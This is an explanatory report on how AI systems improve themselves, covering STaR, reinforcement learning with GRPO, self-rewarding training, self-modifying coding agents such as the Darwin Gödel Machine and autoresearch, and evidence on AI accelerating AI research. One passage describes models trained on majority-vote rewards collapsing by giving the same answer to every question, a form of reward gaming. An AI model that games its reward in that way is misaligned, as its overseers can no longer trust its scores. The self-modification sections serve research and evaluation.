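The simplest version comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". It needs a language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples that show the model how to write out its reasoning. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
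2. A program keeps the attempts that reached the right answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps this reasoning if it works, but deletes the hint.
4. The original model trains on everything the program kept.
5. The newly trained model goes back to the first step, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

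Each round of training restarts from the original weights to avoid overfitting, so only the improved training data carries over. Without hints, the loop stalls because a question the model always fails adds nothing to the training data, and the model never learns from the questions it most needs to learn from.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On five-option common-sense questions, the model scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after training to give answers without reasoning. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, nearly matching a model 30 times larger that was trained directly on the answers. On school mathematics, the score rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

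The addition results are the most interesting evidence on new ability. GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, but after 16 rounds of training it got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right. Without hints, it generally had to master sums of one length before it could make progress on the next. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen. Addition is an unusually favourable case, though, because column addition repeats one short procedure.

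STaR checks only the answer, so it also trains on reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 five-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess about 12 correctly, so nearly a quarter of the reasoning it trains on will be worthless. With yes-or-no questions, the share rises to 43%. In practice, taking more varied samples made this worse because it produced more right answers from wrong reasoning. Later methods tried to get more out of STaR's training loop. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), V-STaR also uses the wrong solutions to train a verifier, and Quiet-STaR teaches a model to generate a short internal thought at each word or piece of a word.

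### Rewards from outside the model

Reinforcement learning also makes use of failures. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model R1 with a method called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. A program compares each answer with an answer key and gives it a reward r of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄)/σ

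Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes text from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and text from the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so rare successes have a strong effect. DeepSeek reported that training R1-Zero this way, without first training it on worked examples, raised its score on a competition mathematics exam from about 16% to more than 70%.

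If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a problem gives the model no reward signal. The same obstacle stalled STaR. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will include a success less than 1% of the time.

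All the training problems can come from the model itself. In Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model invents small programming tasks and tries to solve them, and a program runs the code to check both the task and the answer. The method raised one 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests by about 10 points. The model still gets outside information every time the code runs, so it isn't learning only from its own reasoning.

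*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) later tried two Absolute Zero models on other tests. The better one solved 40.1% of the hardest problems in a standard mathematics collection and 8.5% of a set of logic puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, solved 49.7% and 18.1%. The Absolute Zero models had started from versions without the chat model's other training, so their lower scores don't show that the self-set problems did any harm. But the scores do suggest that self-set coding tasks are no substitute for that training.

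### One attempt or hundreds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models mostly had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original "base" models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

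Suppose, for example, that a base model is right 60% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half. Training then makes it always right on the first half and always wrong on the second, perhaps because the model stops using an approach that rarely worked.

| Attempts per question | Solved by the base model | Solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
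| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from their base models and can't go beyond them. On a competition exam, the problems a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that test covered only two problems. Changing the training algorithm made little difference. With each of the six tested, the trained model's accuracy on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the share of problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). By contrast, a model trained on reasoning traces from a stronger model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

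The researchers read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems and found that luck explained few of them. Luck could have mattered because 256 attempts give a model many chances to guess. Answers in this competition exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems the researchers checked. The programming results are also evidence against guessing, since a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests that way.

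Training can make a model much more useful while barely changing its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@256 is 92%, while a trained model that succeeds half the time scores nearly 100%. But a user without an answer key couldn't pick out the base model's one right answer in a hundred. The training may also help the model learn more. Once a model reliably handles one step, it can start to solve problems that need several such steps, and those successes provide a new training signal.

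Pass@k also cannot show that an ability was absent. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random words would include a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. If a base model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can infer only that its success rate is probably below about 0.3%. There is therefore no sharp line between an ability that training created and one that it made far more common.

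The choice of problems matters too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This only weakly supports Yue and colleagues, because the base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts, so they were unlikely to reveal a new ability. The researchers also restarted another run that seemed to have levelled off, and 2,000 more steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient scoring designed to separate reasoning from formatting. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

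All these models are also small by current standards. A base model seems very unlikely to produce OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in any feasible number of attempts, but nobody has tried, and OpenAI's system had advantages besides more training.

### New procedures from old steps

ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. After much longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, its model solved some problems that the base model failed to solve even when sampled many times. But it is hard to know whether a skill is new to an ordinary language model, because nobody can check all of its original training data.

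Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for replacing one string with another. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc", which becomes "a". In the reinforcement learning stage, the model earned a reward only if it reduced a long string to the correct single letter. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time would take more text than the limit allowed, so the model could solve them only by finding shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

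With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 17.5% of 80 held-out problems and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could classify every step it wrote. At first, the model improved mostly by applying single rules more reliably. Valid shortcuts then became more common, overtaking single-rule steps about 12,500 iterations into training, and they kept reappearing in later problems.

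A method much like STaR improved faster than reinforcement learning on the same task, then levelled off. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods treat failures. The STaR-like method trains the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including wrong steps that happened not to prevent success. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear more often in the failures.

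This is good evidence that training can give a model procedures it almost never used before. But the base model already knew all the rules, and the text limit ruled out the slow method it would otherwise have used. The new ability was combining familiar steps. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, did something similar when it learned to simplify logic circuits, and some of its shortcuts carried over to a type of problem it had never had to solve in training.

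*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended the strategies a model already had and helped it choose between them, but didn't produce a missing one. The study trained some models to reason only forwards and others only backwards, on problems with two to five steps. Reinforcement learning carried part of this skill over to problems with six to nine steps, but accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward models and 50% for the backward ones. A model that had learned both strategies did better because it could learn which to use. This is compatible with Abdulsalam and colleagues' result, since combining two known rules is easier than discovering a different approach to a problem.

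A little outside help may give a model a strategy it lacks. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model solved only after many attempts, or failed to solve in 256. They gave the model teacher-written reasoning for 20 of these, then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's reasoning comes from outside, so this isn't pure self-training. But the teacher supplied so few examples that the lack of a first success may have been holding these models back more than a lack of capacity.

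### Training without an answer key

If the model supplies the reward itself, there is less reason to expect new abilities. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* formally describes what such training can do as "sharpening", which means moving probability onto answers the model already rates highly.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives the complete answer y to question x, and let y\*(x) be the answer it rates highest. In the paper's main analysis the rating is log π(y|x), so y\*(x) is simply the likeliest complete answer. A model usually writes one word at a time and may rarely produce this answer, even though it would recognise it as likely. The trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

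π̂(y\*(x)|x) ≥ 1 − δ for at least a share 1 − ε of the questions.

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, for example, the trained model gives its favoured answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of the questions. The number of samples needed to train it depends on how often the original model produced that answer. The paper measures this by the coverage coefficient, C = E[1/π(y\*(x)|x)], which is the average over all questions of one divided by the original model's probability of giving the favoured answer. If the model gives its favoured answer once in 20 attempts on every question, C is 20, and if it does so once in a million, C is a million. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C. Actively exploring unusual answers can avoid this requirement, but only under extra assumptions about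 the structure of the model.

The theory also assumes that the trained model can represent the sharpened set of probabilities. More importantly, the definition of sharpening doesn't require the favoured answer to be right. Sharpening helps only if the answers the model is more confident in are more often right, which has to be tested. In the paper's experiments, right answers tended to be more likely than wrong ones for every combination of model and task. Training Phi-3.5-Mini on the most likely of 50 answers improved its accuracy, relative to its starting level, by about 19% on competition-style mathematics but only 2% on school mathematics. Likelihood also favours short answers, since every added word lowers the probability of the whole. In one case, choosing the most likely answer made a model worse because it discarded useful reasoning.

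A model can also explicitly grade its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a version of Llama 2 did this for open-ended requests and trained to prefer the responses it graded higher. An automatic judge preferred the first version's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time, and the third version's 20.4% of the time. This large gain shows that the responses seemed better to another model, but not that the reasoning in them was more often correct.

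Qi and colleagues used a stricter test. In their puzzles, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the model has to work out who is which. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder. Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. Training then favoured answers the model had mostly judged right over those it had mostly judged wrong. For comparison, they also ran the training with verdicts from an answer key instead of the model's own. All the training in the table used puzzles with two or three people.

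| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round, own verdicts | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round, answer key | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One round with own verdicts, then one with answer key | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

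The model improved on puzzles of every size, but after three rounds it still failed about four-fifths of those with six to eight people. Qi and colleagues conclude that it can't supply the training signal needed to master them. Their conclusion is partly an inference, because they never trained the model on puzzles of that size. But the last row supports it, because true verdicts on small puzzles raised the model's score on large ones far more than further rounds of its own verdicts did.

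The gains also shrank quickly, from 9.7 points in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The last figure overstates the typical gain, because it comes from the best of four settings and the other three scored below the best result of the second round. As the sharpening account predicts, three rounds raised single-attempt accuracy by 13 points but barely changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts, which went from 78.0% to 78.8%.

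More surprisingly, the first round made the model a better judge. Before training, it accepted 26 of 50 right answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones. Afterwards, it accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Gains need this kind of feedback to compound, because a better judge should produce better training data, but here the gains still shrank.

A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, scored almost as well without the answer key as with it. Its overall score rose from 47.5% to 52.8% when it criticised and revised its answers before training on them, compared with 53.6% after a round with the key. The 1-billion-parameter version gained almost nothing from its own verdicts. Size may not fully explain this, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only about 2 points from its own verdicts but 13 from the key. Gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 1.6 points on one standard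 test, and doubling the training data it generated from 20,000 to 40,000 examples lowered its scores on some tests.

A model can also be trained without a judge by using its own most common answer in place of the answer key. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) found that this at first improved performance in mathematics about as much as training on the real answers did, but performance collapsed with further training. The reward measured agreement among the model's attempts, and a model can make them all agree by giving the same answer to every question. Under GRPO, such a model cannot recover, because its attempts all receive the same reward, which makes every advantage zero.

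Even if a model never learns this trick, training makes a wrong answer more common when that answer wins the vote. This probably contributed to R-Zero's decline after its fourth round. Agreement between answers doesn't show that they are correct, so a developer who uses this kind of reward needs to keep some problems with known answers out of the training to detect a drop in accuracy.

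## Agents that rewrite their own code and instructions

Usually only a model's developer can change its weights by training it. But anyone who can run a model can change its scaffold, the code and instructions around it, and a coding agent can make these changes itself. Several systems now do this repeatedly, keeping the versions that score well. The model's weights stay fixed, so any gain has to come from using the model better.

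### The Darwin Gödel Machine

One of the best-documented examples comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with a deliberately simple coding agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Their system then produced 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel, by repeating these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds only the original agent.
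2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, then more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of being chosen as a parent is proportional to s/(1 + n), where n is the number of working offspring it already has and s = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>), which rises steeply as the agent's score α approaches 50%. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working offspring is therefore about as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth and has none. Weaker agents can thus still become parents, which mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse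 than their own parents.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real open-source software, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-built open-source agent with a reproducible score got 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is more reliable because the search picked the winning agent for its score on the smaller set. The SWE-bench result may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

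The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began retrying after producing an empty change, and writing several solutions and having a model choose the best. Retrying and writing several solutions use more computation per task, and the better agents did cost more to run, so part of the gain came from extra computation.

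Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent can be a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; only the latest working agent can be a parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is the most relevant to compounding. When the original agent wrote every change, the early gains soon tapered off. 51.3% of the new agents could edit code when improved agents wrote the changes, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did. This suggests the agents got better at modifying agents. However, the full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, so some of the difference may be due to the extra computation.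 Chance is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% with the original scaffold to 59.5%, and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original scaffold scored slightly higher than o3-mini with the evolved one.

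People chose the underlying models, the benchmarks, the rules for choosing parents and the prompt that asked o1 for ideas, and the agents did not change them. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept raising the score.

### Why testing replaced proof

The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it will achieve its goal. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI agent. An extra testing tool might help one model and make another perform worse, depending on how each was trained, so a proof would need an exact account of the model's behaviour on every task it might meet. A benchmark can estimate a change's effect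 without such an account, but the estimate is noisy. For an agent that solves half of 60 tasks, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the system will sometimes mistake a harmful change for a useful one.

A benchmark also measures only how well an agent solves tasks now, not how good its descendants will be. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents with higher scores will produce better descendants, because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that Ren and colleagues describe, relies less on this assumption and guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

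### AlphaEvolve and AutoResearch

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies a similar search to programs other than itself. It keeps a population of candidate programs, and a language model makes altered versions of some of the better ones. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and the evaluator that scores the candidates.

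Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the code that trains Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on. AlphaEvolve's developers, Novikov and colleagues, reported in 2025 that it made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time, so by Amdahl's law even an instantaneous version couldn't have saved more than that. If every generation of Gemini saved another 1%, training time would halve after about 69 generations. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the improvements took months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

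People also did much of the work around the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to generate and test about 2,500 designs for probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. They typically started with a small run, investigated why results on separate data lagged behind the score being optimised, and then did a larger run.

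In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a much simpler system in which an agent edits one file containing the design and training code of a small language model. The agent trains the model for five minutes, measures how well it predicts text it was not trained on, and keeps the edit if the result improves. It can run about 100 experiments a night. A person writes the agent's instructions, and the agent is not allowed to change the data preparation or the test.

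Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent, which was improving a much smaller model rather than itself, ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes. Together they cut the time needed to train a somewhat larger model by 11%. Hundreds of experiments on the same test text could favour changes that suit only that text, so the result on the larger model is important evidence that the improvements were real. Some critics said that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, a set of older methods that automatically search for better model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker because they lacked a language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments.

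The same approach works for other software whose performance is easy to measure. Willison describes a developer who had Claude perform 90 experiments on code that runs a model too large to fit in a computer's memory.

Reports differ on whether the gains from this kind of loop last. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026), the loop ran with a DeepSeek model and found two useful changes in the first three experiments, but then kept proposing the same changes, with up to 22 rejections in a row. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) did better with a loop that divides the work among several agents, improving all three training recipes it started from. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports that its gains continued over a week of computation. According to its mathematical analysis, however, the loop approaches the best result among the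 configurations it can reach, so the gains must eventually flatten unless that set grows.

### Changing the method of improvement

Qu and Lu tried to get past the early stall by adding an outer loop. Every ten experiments, the same DeepSeek model read the program that ran the search, looked for weaknesses and wrote new code to change how the search worked. One addition stopped the agent from returning to settings it had recently tried, and another made it explore settings it had neglected. People still chose the model, the score, the number of experiments and the outer loop's procedure for writing the new code.

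After 30 experiments, the ordinary loop had lowered the small model's prediction error by 0.009 on average, from about 1.10 bits per byte of text. The version with both the outer loop and regular adjustments to the search settings lowered it by 0.045. Most of this reduction came from training on less text before each update, which allowed more updates in five minutes on the researchers' graphics card. Two of the three runs found this change, while the third lowered the error by only 0.011.

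The experiment doesn't clearly show that the new search methods were responsible. In two of a separate set of three runs, the system made the same discovery even though the outer loop's code apparently never took effect. Qu and Lu say they would need at least ten runs per condition for reliable estimates. They also didn't test whether the outer loop could improve itself.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by combining the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes improvements into a single program, all of which the system can edit. The original design relied on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at rewriting its own code. The change matters most outside programming, where that assumption fails. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better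 at rewriting its code.

The new system's gains on Polyglot were comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. It did significantly better than the original at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots. It also gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions.

In the most interesting test, researchers took an improver that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics and moved it to grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. It still produced better agents. In a further comparison, nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements rather than the part that solves tasks. This is close to the direct test for compounding, which gives old and new versions the same fresh improvement task.

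However, one successful transfer doesn't show that each generation improves faster than the last. The underlying models, tasks and scoring were fixed, and so was the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. *Hyperagents* says the results do not yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

Other systems allow changes to different parts of the process. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) compares pairs of its own earlier versions to revise the roles of several agents, what they tell one another and the order they work in. It seems to help mainly by giving each agent more relevant and less repetitive information. *Harness-S* (2026) mentions AIDE², which applies the loop to research agents, and RRSI, which favours edits likely to work on other tasks.

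Letting an agent rewrite more of its scaffold doesn't remove the limits of a frozen model. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, unlimited improvement would require changing the model and continually adding tests, because a system that optimises against a fixed set of tests eventually overfits to it.

### Better scaffolds or more attempts

Because these searches run the same tasks many times, some of their gains may come from trying more often. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared scaffold rewriting with simpler methods on 89 command-line tasks, using three models and giving each method five attempts or rounds per task. In one experiment, the models could rely only on their own judgement, while in the other they could also see whether an attempt passed the task's tests.

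| Method | Own judgement: final answer right | Test results available: at least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the attempt | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Rewriting a shared scaffold without test results lowered the average score slightly, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With test results, the best rewritten scaffold solved 69.7% of tasks on a single attempt, only about two percentage points more than the original.

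Equal budgets are a demanding standard, because people can reuse a better scaffold on thousands of later tasks without repeating the search. But this only helps if the changes work on new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that they generalised poorly. Different starting points probably explain much of the contrast with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its first agent lacked basic editing tools and solved 20% of its tasks, whereas the agents in this experiment already solved about two-thirds of theirs.

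Scaffold rewriting did better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, rewriting the scaffold for each game beat repeated revision by 80% at equal cost. On another set of games, the advantage was 11%. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to the room for improvement, the need to adapt to unfamiliar rules, and the detailed feedback that games provide. Scaffold rewriting may therefore help most when an agent faces something new and can see how well each change worked.

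### Lessons stored between tasks

An agent that stores notes between tasks can also change while people are using it. For example, it might discover that a company's database rejects a certain date format, and use the right one the following week. Its weights haven't changed, but the system is no longer quite the one its developer tested, which complicates any duty to check it before release.

Some systems change more than their notes. Live-SWE-Agent, which Ren and colleagues also describe, modifies its own tools while working on a software problem. *Harness^2* (2026) studies an agent that handles a stream of tasks and never returns to a completed one. Work on each task can add reusable scaffolds and lessons to the part of the system that makes later improvements, so notes can make the agent better at improving itself as well as at the next task. But the agent never sees the correct answers,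 so it has to judge for itself which lessons are worth keeping, and the experiments on self-correction suggest that it will sometimes be wrong.

The gains from memory depend on how much new tasks resemble old ones. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and 30% of those failures have recurring causes and could be prevented by a note. Perfect notes would reduce its failure rate to 28%, and more notes of the same kind wouldn't lower it further. To improve beyond that, the agent would need lessons that apply to unfamiliar problems, or a better model.

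Old lessons can also mislead an agent when the system around it changes. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) gives agents new tools, skills or helper agents in stages, and tests whether their stored experience helps or hinders them as they adapt. It found that expanding the scaffold in this way can cause a kind of forgetting, even though the tasks stay the same. For instance, an agent that has saved a note about a workaround for a missing tool might keep using the workaround after the tool arrives. A person can read and delete the note, which is much easier than finding and removing a bad habit from a model's weights, but someone first has to notice that the note is causing failures.

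## Whether AI work on AI research speeds up progress

Improving a scaffold does not change the model inside it, but in the largest of the five loops, AI agents help build the next model. The question is whether their work makes that model arrive sooner or turn out better. No developer can rerun a year of research without the agents, so the evidence is indirect. Developers count the code and experiments their staff produce, ask staff how much faster they work, and track how quickly scores rise from one model to the next. But code output can grow eightfold while research speeds up much less, and faster research may not make models improve any faster.

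### Code and judgement at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. Staff also can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck.

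Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would never have assigned someone to the job for that long.

Claude's progress at running experiments is clearer. Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up a small training program. Within a year, Claude went from making it about 3 times faster to about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic adds that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs don't get 52 times faster.

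In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, but they worked a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as many as the researchers, and used about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

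AI's ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic searched its researchers' coding sessions and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

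On a comparison set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates held generally, Claude would make the better choice more than half the time only if over 68% of researchers' decisions were poor. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because it compares models on the same moments. It suggests that Claude's research judgement is improving, but not that it is now better than the researchers'.

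### From more code to faster research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would imply for research. Kwa (2026) treats research output as the product of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and interpreting results. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and code output has multiplied by M while the other work has stayed the same, then research output per person has multiplied by

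U = M<sup>β</sup>

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, U is about 2.8. This version assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa varied that assumption widely, and U stayed within about 3% of 2.8. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most have doubled their useful code. An eightfold rise is therefore some evidence against the strictest form of Amdahl's law.

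That holds only if the extra code is useful. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the increase in code from eight times to 4.4 times. Research output then rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1 in a more detailed model where AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. However, the calculation includes only AI's help with code. Kwa settles on a factor of about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

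Even if AI made each researcher 2.8 times as productive, the company's pace of progress wouldn't double, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that research speed is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Under this rule, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes about 3.5 times the labour. So the figures on code are compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace.

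### Estimates from staff

Developers can also estimate the effect of AI by asking their staff. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that for a literal fourfold gain, AI would have to be as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post calls that very unlikely.

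There are good reasons to discount such estimates. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the experiment shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. A later survey by METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. The tasks people are doing faster may be ones that matter less. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse.

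### OpenAI's agent workdays

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also says that its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't speed up as much.

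OpenAI's research organisation runs agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they discover. The figure would double if the agents took twice as long over the same jobs.

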